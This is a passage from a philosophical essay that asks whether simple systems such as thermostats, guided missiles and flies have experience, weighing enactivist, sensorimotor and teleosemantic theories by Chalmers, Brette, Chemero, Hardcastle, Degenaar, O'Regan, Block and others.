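Chalmers sets out his reasoning in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* Lloyd, a philosopher, had looked for the simplest information processing that could underlie experience and settled on connectionist networks, in which simple units pass signals to one another. One of his examples was NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English. Chalmers asks why Lloyd stopped at networks. Like a small network, a thermostat takes an input, transforms it in a simple non-linear way and produces an output. If a network of five units can model consciousness, he reasons, we should be able to learn something from a single unit too.

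The thermostat meets most of Lloyd's conditions. We can interpret its states as representing the temperature, and it captures the distinction between hot and cold, which matters in our own experience. It lacks superposition, in which the same units carry several pieces of information at once. Chalmers first offers to add a second unit, making a "superthermostat", but then decides that this is unnecessary, because experience could be much simpler than ours, which is rich in this way. He imagines an injured creature that has lost every distinction except the one between hot and cold, and suggests that it would still experience those.

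Chalmers then considers other conditions that might rule out experience in simpler systems. He finds the ability to report too demanding, since dogs and cats probably have experience without it. He also doubts that experience requires thinking about one's own mental states, because we seem to experience the edges of our visual field without thinking about the experience. Complexity alone doesn't explain why a system would have experience. Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction do, so if experience requires it too, complexity must make some function possible, and that function is hard to identify. If dogs have experience without language or a concept of self, it is hard to see why mice or flies would not. Human colour vision seems to depend essentially on the visual system drawing certain distinctions and making the results available for controlling behaviour, which even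 a very simple system might do.

Chalmers removes one condition after another, and so comes close to the general premise of the thermostat argument, that whatever uses information to form its actions is an experiencer. But he says only that it seems "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

The injured creature supports this less than it seems to. It suggests that an experience could be as simple as the difference between hot and cold, but not that a system that simple could have one. The creature still has a brain and a body, and its one remaining experience may depend on them. Chalmers also examines only a few conditions. He doesn't ask, for instance, whether an experiencer has to maintain itself or have a particular kind of history, so a radical enactivist could still look for a constraint among conditions like these.

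The rest of Chalmers's commentary makes it difficult for a radical enactivist to borrow his argument. Lloyd conceded that NETtalk has no experience and called it a model of experience. Chalmers finds it even harder to believe that NETtalk models experience than that it has experience, because a model has to explain what it models. Models of processing explain how a system draws distinctions and acts on them. They don't explain why there is any experience, and making them more complex wouldn't change that. He thinks we may have to accept the link between processing and experience as basic, which could amount to a kind of dualism. If so, any experience a thermostat has would be something over and above its activity. A radical enactivist can agree with Chalmers about the thermostat, but has to hold that the activity is the experience.

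### Brette's objection

Chalmers gives a similar argument in *The Conscious Mind*. Brette retells it in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, moving from a human brain to a mouse brain and then to ever fewer neurons. Why would a billion neurons be conscious but not a million, or a thousand, or one? And if one neuron might be conscious, why not a thermostat?

Brette objects that the descent puts brains and thermostats on a single scale of information-processing systems. This assumes that processing information is what makes a brain conscious, which the argument was meant to establish. In his view, a state carries information about something only for an outside observer who can relate the two. For the thermostat there is no temperature, only a change from one state to another. Replacing its sensor with a random number generator would not change how the rest of the device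 works. Brette concludes that a thermostat can't be conscious of temperature.

Whether replacing the sensor makes a difference depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose a random signal switches on the heater in our example room half of the time. When it is 5 °C outside, the room still averages 20 °C. If the temperature outside falls to 0 °C, the average drops to 15 °C, whereas the real thermostat would run the heater two thirds of the time and keep the room near 20 °C. The device still switches the heater but no longer regulates the room's temperature. Radical enactivists include the surroundings in the activity they identify with experience, so they can reply that replacing the sensor destroys that activity.

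A reader commenting on Brette's post raises another difficulty. Passing a current into a person's visual cortex makes them see a flash of light. The person has an experience even though the input is artificial, so the fact that a thermostat would respond to artificial input doesn't show that it lacks experience. At most, Brette has shown that a thermostat doesn't experience temperature *as* temperature.

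Brette also has a more direct argument, based on the television series *Bewitched*. When Samantha twitches her nose, everyone else freezes until she twitches it again. No time passes for the frozen people, and Brette infers that nothing can have experience while its state is fixed. The switch in our example stays in one position for about 40 minutes at a time, but the sensor's reading and the room's temperature change continuously. Brette leaves open whether the thermostat and the room together might have experience. Radical enactivists already hold that experience takes time and involves the surroundings, so for them the argument is mainly a reason to ask whether the experiencer would be the switch, the thermostat or the whole heating system.

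Brette's alternative is less useful to radical enactivists. He suggests that a brain builds models of how its sensory signals depend on its actions, as scientists build models from experiments. A tiny scientist inside an ordinary thermostat could learn very little, because the device automatically turns each signal into the corresponding action, so signal and action are effectively the same. If the scientist could choose when to heat, it could discover how long the effect of heating lasts and form a crude concept of temperature. Radical enactivists can accept that free exploration matters, but they can't accept that basic minds contain a model of what they explore.

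### Cognition and experience as one phenomenon

Chemero and Michael Silberstein have reasons closer to a radical enactivist's. Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Complexity and Extended Phenomenological-Cognitive Systems*, maintain that cognition and conscious experience are a single phenomenon, which belongs to a system of brain, body and niche (the part of the surroundings to which an animal is attuned). The three influence one another non-linearly, so a small change in one can have a disproportionate effect on another. Silberstein and Chemero explain cognition by this interaction, without representation or computation, and believe their account eliminates the hard problem.

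Hardcastle (2017), in *Radical Embodied Cognition, Affordances, and the (Hard) Problem of Consciousness*, reconstructs and criticises Silberstein and Chemero's reasoning. They think that an animal perceives affordances, and that these affordances are its environment as it experiences it. They combine this with neutral monism, which they trace to William James and which holds that the basic stuff of the world is neither subjective nor objective, and that these are two ways of understanding the same thing. They think the hard problem arises from the computational picture of the mind, because we can easily imagine a machine that computes without experiencing anything.

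A thermostat also interacts non-linearly with its room, since its heater is always either fully on or fully off. If non-linear interaction were enough, the thermostat and the room would together have experience. But Silberstein and Chemero have in mind a more specific kind of system, called interaction-dominant, in which the parts change one another so thoroughly that one can't assign each a separate job. The parts also come together temporarily for a task, as a person and a tool do. In a thermostat, the sensor, switch and heater have fixed jobs, and each could do the same job in another device.

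Requiring interaction-dominance would therefore exclude the thermostat. This would be an architectural constraint, but it would suit a theory of experience as activity because it concerns how an activity unfolds and does not mention content. Researchers also claim they can detect interaction-dominance.

### Pink noise and a faulty mouse

The evidence comes from the small irregularities in how people perform a task. One can break down any fluctuating signal into slow and fast components. Its power spectrum, S(f), gives the strength of the component at each frequency f, and for many signals it roughly follows

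S(f) ∝ 1/f^β

In white noise (β = 0), all frequencies are equally strong, and the value at one moment doesn't help predict the next. In pink noise, also called 1/f noise (β = 1), slow drifts are stronger than fast jitter, so the current value remains correlated with much earlier ones. Its pattern also looks similar on every timescale. Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018), in *The Over-Extended Mind?*, compare this to Romanesco broccoli, whose shape looks the same at any magnification.

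In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) used pink noise to test the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea that someone hammering smoothly pays attention to the work and hardly notices the hammer until it stops working properly. Their experiment used a computer mouse instead of a hammer. Six students tried to keep a dot near the centre of a screen while counting backwards by threes out loud. The dot moved away from their pointer, as a sheep moves away from a dog. Each student completed six 60-second trials. About halfway through each trial, the pointer jumped erratically around its proper position for three seconds.

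A motion tracker followed a marker on the student's hand, and Dotov and colleagues calculated the marker's sideways acceleration. They took a running total of the accelerations and cut it into blocks of n measurements. They then fitted a straight line to each block and calculated the typical deviation from these lines, F(n). This deviation grows roughly as n^α, where α is 0.5 for white noise and 1 for pink noise.

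With a working mouse, α was significantly above 0.5. It fell during the disturbance, but stayed slightly but significantly above the level of white noise, and recovered afterwards. Hardcastle therefore makes the contrast too sharp by describing the pink noise as present until the disruption and back again once it ends. Dotov and colleagues had aimed for a categorical difference but found only a drop. They argue that this fits Heidegger, since their faulty mouse was still partly usable.

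Their second experiment concerned attention. Participants counted down from 400 during a single trial, in which the mouse malfunctioned for six seconds. Dotov and colleagues excluded two people who lost control of the dot and two who forgot to resume counting, which left nine. Those nine counted more slowly during the malfunction and then returned to their earlier pace. Dotov and colleagues think the mouse had drawn some of their attention, though they acknowledge that they measured attention only indirectly.

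Hardcastle considers the link between pink noise and experience the best argument for Chemero's picture, but the experiments support it only weakly. Dotov and colleagues studied hand movements in one group and counting speed in another, and counting speed is an uncertain guide to what someone experiences. More importantly, the participants were conscious throughout, and when the noise was closest to pink they would have been less aware of the mouse because they were attending to the game. The noise might therefore help to show whether a tool has become part of how someone acts, but it can't show whether a system has any experience.

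A later study, *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, found 1/f noise in people's arm movements as they used a rod or an electronic device to judge openings by touch. The noise remained stable across different widths and judgements. This is further evidence that tools can become part of the system that performs a task, but not that the noise varies with what people perceive.

As Meacham and Prado Casanova note, cognitive scientists also disagree about whether pink noise indicates an interaction-dominant system. One reason for caution is that pink noise can arise without interaction. If many independent fluctuations have equal strength and their fading times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their sum can be pink noise over a wide range of frequencies.

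### Do parts of a fly have experience?

Hardcastle's main objection is that such dynamics occur at too many levels. Pink noise is everywhere, even in the flooding of the Nile. She cites recordings from the brains of monkeys performing a visual task. Individual neurons responded to a mixture of colour, motion and context, but researchers could separate these signals in the activity of the whole population, which also combined them with the monkey's choice of movement. She reports similar dynamics in a fly's system for smell. Single neurons seem to have the same pink-noise properties as populations, and so do ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave a neuron.

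If these dynamics are enough for experience, then parts of a fly have experience as well as the fly. Chemero can try to avoid this result through his definition of cognition, which requires an animal to maintain its relation to its environment by coordinating perception and action. A fly's olfactory system isn't an animal, so it has no cognition and therefore no experience. Hardcastle replies that this doesn't explain what is special about the whole animal, since part of a brain also interacts with part of a body and with the surroundings. Chemero has to explain why some interactions are conscious and others are not, just as computational theorists have to explain this for computations. If he instead accepts that pieces of flies are conscious, he has to debate whether odd machines have experience, which he had hoped to avoid.

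Her objection relies on the same doubtful inference as the view she criticises. If pink noise doesn't establish interaction-dominance, an ion channel could produce pink noise without working at all like a person using a mouse. This doesn't help Silberstein and Chemero much, since they would also lose their evidence that the person and the mouse form a single system.

If a radical enactivist accepts that thermostats have experience, one can make the objection without mentioning noise. Some ion channels open when the voltage across a neuron's membrane changes, and the charged particles they let through change that voltage. Such a channel is a minimal action-guiding system by the same standard as a thermostat. So anyone who accepts the general premise must also accept that a human brain contains a vast number of experiencers in addition to the person. Brette similarly objects that integrated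 information theory, which bases consciousness on a mathematical measure of information, would give each brain an infinite number of minds.

The outer boundary of an experiencer is just as unclear. If experience consists in activity that involves the surroundings, perhaps the room is part of what has the experience. A radical enactivist can answer that an activity may involve things that don't perform it, as swimming involves water. In an animal's case, the organism is the obvious performer, but in a heating system we could choose the switch, the thermostat, or the thermostat and heater together. The idea of responsive activity alone doesn't favour any of these.

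Hutto and Myin describe perceptual experience as activity in the world, but they allow that it might depend on the brain alone. In *Phenomenological constraints*, Michael Roberts argues that enactivists should resist this concession if they want to address the explanatory gap. The concession also doesn't explain where the experiencer is in a thermostat, which has no brain, or why the parts of a brain are not experiencers too.

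Hardcastle's proposal is narrower than Chemero's. She connects consciousness to the perception of affordances just before we act. She thinks we can extend our experience through objects we manipulate, but usually not through other living things. Drivers can seem to feel the road through their tyres, but when we coordinate closely with another person, we don't feel that person's feet hit the ground. On this proposal, consciousness isn't identical to all cognition, or even to all cognition in the brain. But "perceiving" an affordance must be more than responding to one, or the thermostat would again count as conscious.

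### Never mind the gap

A radical enactivist might instead reject the question of why any activity comes with experience. Once we know that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet, we don't need to explain why they always have the same mass. Kirchhoff and Hutto argue similarly in their criticism of neurophenomenology that if the physical and the phenomenal are not distinct, there is no gap between them to close. Researchers can then turn to the practical task of using people's descriptions of their experience to guide the analysis of measurements, and vice versa.

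If Kirchhoff and Hutto are right, it is a mistake to ask why a perceiver's activity is accompanied by experience. But we can still ask whether a thermostat's activity is an experience, and the bare identity doesn't settle that. Radical enactivists could make the identity more specific, for example by identifying seeing a red tomato with one precisely described pattern of activity in a human brain, body and surroundings. A thermostat doesn't have that pattern, but neither does an octopus. We couldn't infer that either lacks experience, since other patterns might be experiences too.

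Lloyd, whose networks Chalmers reduced to a thermostat, proposes in *Not-Quite-So Radical Enactivism* to use representation to distinguish conscious activities from others. In *Identity or Dynamic Structure?*, Shaun Gallagher finds it unclear what Kirchhoff and Hutto mean by identity. He prefers to describe the phenomenal and the physical as belonging to one form or structure that unfolds over time. This might describe human experience better, but a thermostat's cycle also has a structure that unfolds over time, so one would still have to say which structures matter for experience.

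*Down the "Preferred Path"* (2016) goes further towards an answer. It agrees with Kirchhoff and Hutto that identities between the phenomenal and the physical need some motivation, and finds it in "dispositional flexibility". A basic thermostat has very little of this, since its thresholds are fixed and it always responds to them in the same way. But dispositional flexibility is a constraint, and the commentary combines it with the claim that experience is inseparable from directedness towards the world. To accept that claim, radical enactivists would have to give up their view that a creature can be directed at something when there is nothing it is like to be so directed.

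### Whether the question goes away

Shani (2020), in *Befuddling the mind*, denies that any identity theory can get rid of the hard problem. He regards the problem as a transcendental challenge, in the Kantian sense of a question about what makes something possible. On this reading, the hard problem starts from the fact that there is experience and asks how the physical world could include it. It doesn't start with a process and a separate experience and ask what joins them. Saying that an experience *is* a physical activity doesn't solve the problem, because we also want to know how a physical activity could be an experience.

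Kirchhoff and Hutto could reply that this demand brings back the distinction they reject, that explanations end somewhere, and that nobody can explain why a thing is identical to itself. That is a reasonable answer if we already have good grounds for believing the identity. But in familiar cases, our grounds are that the identity helps us explain a great deal. Chemists can explain why water boils and freezes as it does from the behaviour of H₂O molecules. If we can't tell from a description of an activity why it feels the way it does, or whether it feels like anything, we have less reason to believe the identity. *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology* raises a related problem for embodied theories in general. They either rely on unexplained consciousness in the body or offer more models of physical processes, which wouldn't satisfy anyone who accepts Chalmers's challenge.

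Shani also considers radical enactivism unstable because it combines deflationism with metaphysical revisionism. A deflationist thinks the hard problem rests on a confusion and that clearing it up leaves nothing to explain. A revisionist thinks we have to change our conception of the physical world.

A radical enactivist could take the deflationary view that we learn to talk about experience from people and animals, so such talk has no clear sense when applied to a thermostat. This would fit Hutto's 2005 description of his thesis as a reminder of what we ordinarily mean by seeing. But if experience is strictly identical to a natural activity, then whether a thermostat has experience depends on whether it engages in that activity, not on how we usually talk about thermostats. There might be borderline cases, as there are with being alive, but we would still need some idea of what they are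 borderline cases of.

It is also hard to reject the question about thermostats without rejecting it about simple animals. Ordinary language gives us little guidance on whether there is anything it is like to be a fly. If there is a fact about this that doesn't depend on how we talk, it must depend on some feature of the fly, and we can ask whether a thermostat has that feature too.

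## Requiring a wide range of abilities, planning and report

If a fly has experience and a thermostat doesn't, an obvious explanation is that the fly can do far more. O'Regan and Noë relied on this idea when they said that a ping-pong robot was far too simple to be able to see. To turn this idea into a constraint, one has to specify which abilities a system needs and how many. Sensorimotor theorists have tried to do this, often starting with the example of a guided missile.

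### What a guided missile can do

The missile that O'Regan and Noë describe uses a camera to chase an enemy plane. When the missile turns left, the image of the plane shifts to the right, and when the missile slows down, the image shrinks. For example, a plane 15 metres wide takes up about 0.57 degrees of the camera's view from 1,500 metres behind, roughly 0.86 degrees if the missile closes to 1,000 metres, and roughly 0.43 degrees if it falls back to 2,000 metres. Turning the missile one degree to the left moves the image one degree to the right at any distance.

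These regularities let the missile follow the plane even though its own movements keep changing the picture. If the missile turns one degree to the left and the image moves 1.5 degrees to the right, the turn accounts for one degree and the plane for the remaining half. A guidance system that corrects its course for only that half degree is tuned to its sensorimotor dependencies and, through them, to the plane. In a broken missile, the camera still registers the plane, but the signal no longer steers the missile properly. What counts as proper steering depends on the missile's purpose. O'Regan and Noë note that if the same device were a funfair ride, it might need to lunge and brake in ways that would be faults in a weapon.

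The missile can use its attunement to the plane only to steer towards it. It can't use the plane's position to decide that the chase is hopeless, to warn another missile or to choose a better place to wait next time.

### From sensing to conscious perception

In *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, Degenaar and O'Regan (2015) build a theory around this limitation. They say the missile has a *sensing capacity*, the ability to be attuned to some aspect of the surroundings by mastering how sensory input currently depends on possible actions. This is an objective property that shows in how a system behaves, and they think it clearly doesn't imply consciousness.

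A *perceptual capacity* is a sensing capacity that belongs to a perceiver. Perceivers can use their sensing capacities in a broad range of situations and express them in a broad range of behaviours. Someone who sees the colour of a tomato can point to it, name its colour or pick it out as the ripest. Degenaar and O'Regan define perceptual capacities without mentioning consciousness, because a definition that mentioned consciousness couldn't help to explain it. They don't claim to have fully defined a perceiver.

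*Conscious perception*, at least in its full-blown form, also requires that the perceiver potentially be able to use what they sense in planning and thought and, for typical human adults, in verbal report. The report requirement is limited to typical adults because a theory that required report of everyone would deny experience to babies and animals. Such a theory would also be useless to a radical enactivist, who studies minds that don't need language.

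A thermostat has a crude sensing capacity, but it uses it in only one kind of situation and responds with only one behaviour. Degenaar and O'Regan can therefore deny that it perceives, let alone consciously.

Block's patient is a harder case because they are nearly blind and nearly paralysed. The theory might exclude them too if it measured breadth by how many things a system can sense or how many ways it can move. But the patient can use a change from dark to light in many ways. They can conclude that it is morning, remember another morning, or decide to blink at a nurse to have the curtains closed. The relevant breadth is therefore the range of ways a system can use what it senses. O'Regan and Noë also say that seeing doesn't require current movement, and that a paralysed person can see if they once had some control over their visual input.

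The patient uses this sensitivity to light almost entirely for thinking and planning, though. A cat with the same injuries could hardly express its sensitivity in behaviour, and it is much less clear what it could plan. Most people would still expect the cat to have some experience. To agree, a sensorimotor theorist would have to count the abilities the cat would have without its injuries, or count very simple kinds of expectation as planning.

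### The absent-minded driver

Degenaar and O'Regan need to require more than a wide range of abilities, because people seem to perceive things without being fully conscious of them. O'Regan and Noë give the example of someone driving while talking to a friend. The driver steers and adjusts speed to the traffic but doesn't notice that the car ahead is red. O'Regan and Noë say that the driver is no different from an automatic pilot with respect to such details. The driver becomes aware of the colour by attending to it and thinking about it, mentioning it to the friend or using it to make a decision.

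O'Regan and Noë's extra condition requires the perceiver to *make use* of the relevant mastery in thought and planning, while Degenaar and O'Regan's requires only that the perceiver's sensitivity be *potentially* usable in this way. If potential use is enough, the absent-minded driver may already meet the condition, since a question from the friend would make them think about the red car. If actual use is necessary, we are conscious of far less than we usually suppose. We rarely think about the pressure of a chair or the hum of a fridge, but they may still contribute to our experience when we don't.

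The example also doesn't establish that a driver who sees the red car absent-mindedly has no experience of it. The driver may experience it dimly and immediately forget it. O'Regan and Noë allow for intermediate cases, such as a driver who doesn't notice that a traffic light is red but still realises, because of the light, that they are going to be late. Their conclusion that all seeing involves some awareness and some unawareness seems right about people, but it makes absent-minded driving poor evidence about machines. If the driver is slightly aware of everything that affects their driving, the example isn't one of perception without experience.

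### How wide is wide enough?

Degenaar and O'Regan admit that it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to draw a precise line between perceivers and other systems. Vagueness alone is no objection, since there is no precise line between hills and mountains either. But the theory should at least explain what makes one system's range of abilities broader than another's, and we can't measure this by counting programs, or inputs and outputs. O'Regan and Noë imagine a missile that stores separate programs for chasing different kinds of plane and picks the one that fits its target. It can cope with more situations than a simpler missile, but adding a fiftieth program doesn't seem to bring it closer to seeing. Similarly, a thermostat that controls 20 rooms has more inputs and outputs than one that controls a single room, but it does the same thing for each room.

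Adding planning and report to the requirements doesn't help much. A thermostat could predict when its owner will come home, start heating an hour earlier and announce that the room is getting cold. Degenaar and O'Regan grant that adding such abilities to a machine doesn't make us willing to call it conscious, at least while its range of abilities remains severely restricted. They regard this as the central problem of their paper. Does the machine just need more perceptual capacities and more ways to express them, or does it need something of another kind, such as a living thing's ability to produce itself?

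Degenaar and O'Regan answer by comparing consciousness with intelligence. A machine that can do only one thing can't do it intelligently, since we call an action more or less intelligent only in relation to a broader range of capacities. Yet intelligence may be just the flexible use of many ordinary capacities, with no special capacity added to them. They suggest the same is true of perceptual consciousness. Since this view appeals to fewer kinds of process than its rivals, they treat it as the default and ask what it leaves out.

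The comparison explains why a talking thermostat seems no better than a silent one. A single spoken warning adds one more fixed response and hardly any flexibility. But intelligence and experience may not be alike in the way the argument requires. Little seems to depend on whether a pocket calculator is slightly intelligent or not intelligent at all. It is harder to dismiss the question of whether a simple system has a faint experience or none, because a faint experience is still an experience. Degenaar and O'Regan say that consciousness may come in degrees, but they don't say how much breadth a system needs to be conscious at all.

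### A living missile and a robot that runs on batteries

To compare their view with one that requires life, Degenaar and O'Regan imagine two extreme cases. The first is a living system with the missile's sensorimotor capacities and a basic metabolism. Artificial parts feed it only when it guides the missile successfully, so its tracking becomes part of how it stays alive. The second is an artificial system that can do almost everything a human can. It walks, talks, responds to people's moods, shows signs of emotion, and behaves differently towards what it notices and what it reacts to unconsciously. It also writes papers on the mystery of its own consciousness. But it runs on batteries, doesn't produce or repair itself, and eventually wears out.

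They think the robot has perceptual experience and the living missile doesn't. They aren't sure such a robot is possible, since perhaps only a self-producing system could acquire so many abilities. Even then, they say, life would matter because it made those abilities possible, much as scaffolding may be necessary for building a stone bridge without being part of the bridge. So artificial consciousness would require artificial life only if nothing else could produce the abilities.

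Degenaar and O'Regan's main reason is that we learn to speak of conscious perception by observing what people do and say, not by investigating their metabolism. They follow Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that an inner process "stands in need of outer criteria". If the robot met every ordinary criterion and we still denied that it was conscious because it ran on batteries, we would have separated the concept from the practice that gave it meaning. They acknowledge that this is controversial and don't claim to have proved it.

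The argument moves quickly from how we recognise something to what it is. People recognised water by its look and taste long before anyone knew it was H₂O, but a liquid that only looked and tasted the same wouldn't be water. Block uses this comparison against O'Regan in a debate published in 2012. O'Regan replies that experience is a capacity, not a stuff like water, and that life is a better comparison because we can imagine living things made of quite different materials. If he is right, it makes sense to judge the robot by its abilities. But the fact that we use abilities as evidence doesn't show that he is right, since we would do that on either view.

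### O'Regan's two kinds of access

O'Regan's book *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell* (2011) gives a more detailed account of the step from perceiving to perceiving consciously. In *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"*, O'Regan and Block (2012) describe the book's position that sensorimotor laws determine the quality of an experience, such as whether it is of red or green, while cognitive access determines whether it is conscious. On this account, a driver who absent-mindedly stops at a red light is using the fact that the laws characteristic of red currently apply. To be conscious of the red, the driver must also have access to the fact that they are using it. Silverman (2017), in *Sensorimotor Theory and the Problems of Consciousness*, reports that the book also requires a psychological self, since conscious thoughts and sensations always belong to a unified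 subject.

An ordinary thermostat has no access to the fact that it is responding to cold. But an engineer could add a circuit that monitors the switch, records what it responds to and adjusts the thresholds when it flips too often. If that isn't access, it must be because the circuit doesn't belong to a self. O'Regan would then need to explain what a self is without assuming that a self already has experience.

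Block makes a related objection that appreciating a law about inputs and outputs requires thinking of them in some way. If that way of thinking already involves experience, the theory presupposes what it was meant to explain. If it doesn't, a machine or a Martian could appreciate the same law without any experience. O'Regan answers that the quality of an experience comes from being tuned to the laws, not from access, and that a Martian with different senses couldn't be tuned to the human laws of red. This reply deals with the Martian, but not with a machine that has suitable senses and a circuit that monitors them.

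Block also asks which laws determine what an experience is like. He cites an experiment by Goodale and Murphy, who placed five rectangular blocks between 5 and 70 degrees from people's line of sight and measured the gap between thumb and forefinger as people reached for them. The grip was about equally accurate at all angles, although conscious discrimination is roughly ten times worse at 70 degrees than at 5. Block infers that some laws guide action without affecting how things look, and that we can't identify the laws that do affect it without appealing to conscious perception. O'Regan replies that *all* the laws to which the brain is tuned, and which make a difference to behaviour, contribute to the experience, so being able to grip well is part of what peripheral vision is like. This reply is consistent, but it means that O'Regan can't exclude simple systems by selecting among laws. A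 thermostat's single law also makes a difference to its behaviour, so he has to rely on access to exclude it.

Access may not be able to do this. O'Regan tells Block that consciousness is "entirely independent" of whether an experience has "something it's like". He attributes the latter to features such as bodiliness and grabbiness, and a thermostat has crude versions of both. So on one reading, a system without access isn't conscious but might still be an experiencer. O'Regan more likely means that these features determine what an experience is like once there is access to it. In that case access makes the difference between some feeling and none, which leaves open Block's question of why it should.

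Block's most persistent objection concerns dreams and mental images. He asks O'Regan for one sensorimotor law that applies to seeing red, imagining red and dreaming of red, but not to the corresponding experiences of green. O'Regan replies that in vivid imagery and some dreams, the brain is in a state similar to its state when a person really interacts with something red. Block regards this as giving up the theory, because it implies that a brain in a vat could have the same experience without ever having had a body. O'Regan accepts that it could, provided the vat creates a perfect illusion of an environment and the brain has encoded a past that includes seeing red things. He still maintains that the experience is the interaction that the brain state normally enables, not the brain state itself.

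Block has the stronger argument in this exchange. If the brain in the vat experiences red without any interaction, *its* experience can't be the interaction. A radical enactivist would find O'Regan's concession even harder to make, since it means giving up the view that experience is activity in an environment. They would do better to deny that the isolated brain has the experience, or to insist that a dream is itself an activity of an embodied creature.

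### Readiness to think and speak

Silverman tries to explain why we are perceptually conscious at all, rather than why red looks different from green. He divides this into the familiar hard problem and an easy problem, which is to find a principled reason why some physical things are conscious and others aren't. The thermostat argument mainly concerns the easy problem, which nobody has solved.

Silverman's solution builds on O'Regan's but drops the separate requirement of a self. He argues that a driver who is ready to think about the red car ahead sees it consciously, even if they aren't ready to think "I see a red car". He takes cognitive access to be a whole person's readiness to think about, plan around or communicate what they perceive, whereas philosophers usually take it to mean that a representation in the brain is available to further brain processes. He agrees with Hutto and Myin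 that nobody has explained how brain states could have content, except as a stipulation or a useful fiction. Consciousness isn't a fiction, so he thinks it can't consist in having such content.

A machine can easily appear to have this readiness. Silverman notes that some chess computers announce their moves without understanding what they announce. He therefore requires genuine language, which he explains by drawing on Maturana and Varela. Language users coordinate their behaviour with learned, arbitrary signs, and each use of a sign helps shape how the community uses it later. Thinking is a silent, abbreviated form of the same activity. A thermostat that plays a recorded warning doesn't take part in this activity.

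This is a principled way to exclude the talking thermostat, but it may also exclude every animal without language. To avoid that, Silverman suggests that animals may have another kind of conscious perception if they have cognitive control, which he tentatively explains in terms of behaviour. An animal's activity is attentive when its movements are mostly directed at one object. The animal itself controls the activity when we can't easily predict its movements from its surroundings and need to know about its internal states or its past. The activity is planned to the extent that it shows regularities only over longer periods.

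A thermostat comes close to meeting these criteria if we take them literally. It has a one-bit memory, so we can't always predict what it will do from the present temperature alone. All of its behaviour concerns one thing, and a programmable model follows a pattern that repeats only once a week. Silverman can reply that his criteria apply to action, which he defines as purposeful doing, and that a capacity is something a subject can choose to exercise. A thermostat doesn't choose anything, but if that is why it's excluded, we need an account of choice that applies to a mouse and doesn't mention experience.

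People who are completely paralysed raise a different difficulty, because they can't exercise any capacity for movement. Silverman answers that they keep the relevant dispositions, since they would speak and act if the paralysis ended. One might object that a dead person would also speak if they were alive. Silverman replies that the paralysed person has a disposition but is prevented from acting on it, whereas the dead person has no disposition, and that appropriate brain activity can mark the difference. This allows Silverman to say that Block's patient has experience. It also means that two equally motionless bodies can differ in experience because of what is going on inside them, so experience doesn't depend only on the range of visible behaviour.

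Silverman doesn't expect a sharp boundary. He compares asking whether perception without thought is conscious to asking whether viruses are alive, which depends partly on the most useful definition of "life". He argues that introspection can't settle the question, because once we think about an experience, it is no longer an experience without thought. That is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about absent-minded driving. But a definition can't make it true or false that there is something it is like to be a mouse or a thermostat. Silverman himself says that what it is like to be a creature is just what it is to perceive or think as the creature does, described from its own point of view, and that this may fall short of what we would call consciousness. So his definition of consciousness could exclude a system without showing that there is nothing it is like to be that system.

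### Giving up know-how

Sensorimotor theorists describe all these abilities in terms of mastery or practical knowledge. Loughlin argues in *Sensorimotor knowledge and the radical alternative* that they should drop these terms and "go radical". He begins with evidence that people can perceive without moving. A 74-year-old woman who had been given an anaesthetic and muscle-blocking drugs later recalled the pain of the incision, someone walking around her and the surgeon's remark that the tumours were hard to remove. Sensorimotor theorists can answer that perceiving requires know-how acquired through earlier movement, not movement at the time.

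Loughlin thinks this answer leaves them open to a more serious objection from Block, who distinguishes what causes an experience from what constitutes it. If movement was necessary only for acquiring the know-how, it may have shaped the brain, and the brain may now be enough for the experience. Andy Clark makes a similar point about devices that turn a camera's picture into vibrations on the skin. Blind users have to move with the device before they report objects in the space around them, but this could be because movement trains their brains.

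To solve this, Loughlin follows Hutto in saying that facts about our embodiment and our active engagement with things determine what experience is like, whether or not we know those facts. The same things would then produce and constitute the experience, so Block couldn't separate the two. Loughlin adds that anyone who gives the brain a special role because it processes contentful information has to solve Hutto and Myin's hard problem of content. Paralysed people are still embodied, and their experience resembles other people's to the extent that their embodiment does.

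This doesn't quite answer Block. Saying that the same facts produce and constitute an experience denies his distinction without showing that it fails to apply. Block also doesn't need to appeal to content, since he could hold that experience depends on the biology of the brain. And the account of paralysis seems to predict that experience changes considerably when someone can no longer move, but Block cites temporarily paralysed people who reported otherwise. Loughlin could say that the relevant facts about their bodies hardly changed, but then he needs to say which facts those are.

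The same gap matters for the missile, which Loughlin doesn't discuss. It has a body, a camera with particular properties and an active engagement with a plane. If facts like these constitute experience wherever they occur, the missile has experience. O'Regan and Noë credited even a broken missile with a sort of mastery, and so with some know-how. They and Degenaar denied it experience because it can use that mastery in so few ways and can't use it in thought or planning. A radical enactivist who gives up know-how can therefore still require breadth, provided they describe it as a pattern in what a system does and not as a store of knowledge. They can't as easily require thought and report, which on Hutto and Myin's account involve content when they depend on language. For basic minds, that leaves only a wide and flexible range of responses to separate a fly from a missile. Nobody in this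 debate has explained why widening that range should add experience to activity that lacked it.

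## Requiring a history of selection or learning

A fly and a missile also differ in how they came to respond as they do. Flies dodge a hand because ancestors that dodged predators left more offspring, while a missile chases planes because engineers built it to. A radical enactivist can appeal to this difference without borrowing from a rival theory, since natural selection is already central to Hutto and Myin's account of basic minds. But they use selection to explain how a creature can be directed at something in the world, and a radical enactivist would need a further argument to show that it matters for experience.

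### Set up to be set off

Teleosemantic theories use biological function to explain content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their proponents usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz applies this idea to emotions. He thinks a mental representation is a state that evolution or learning has "set up to be set off" by something. Fear involves a racing heart, but it represents danger, because the bodily reaction is there to detect danger. Emotions can misfire, as when alcohol makes someone sad although they haven't lost anything.

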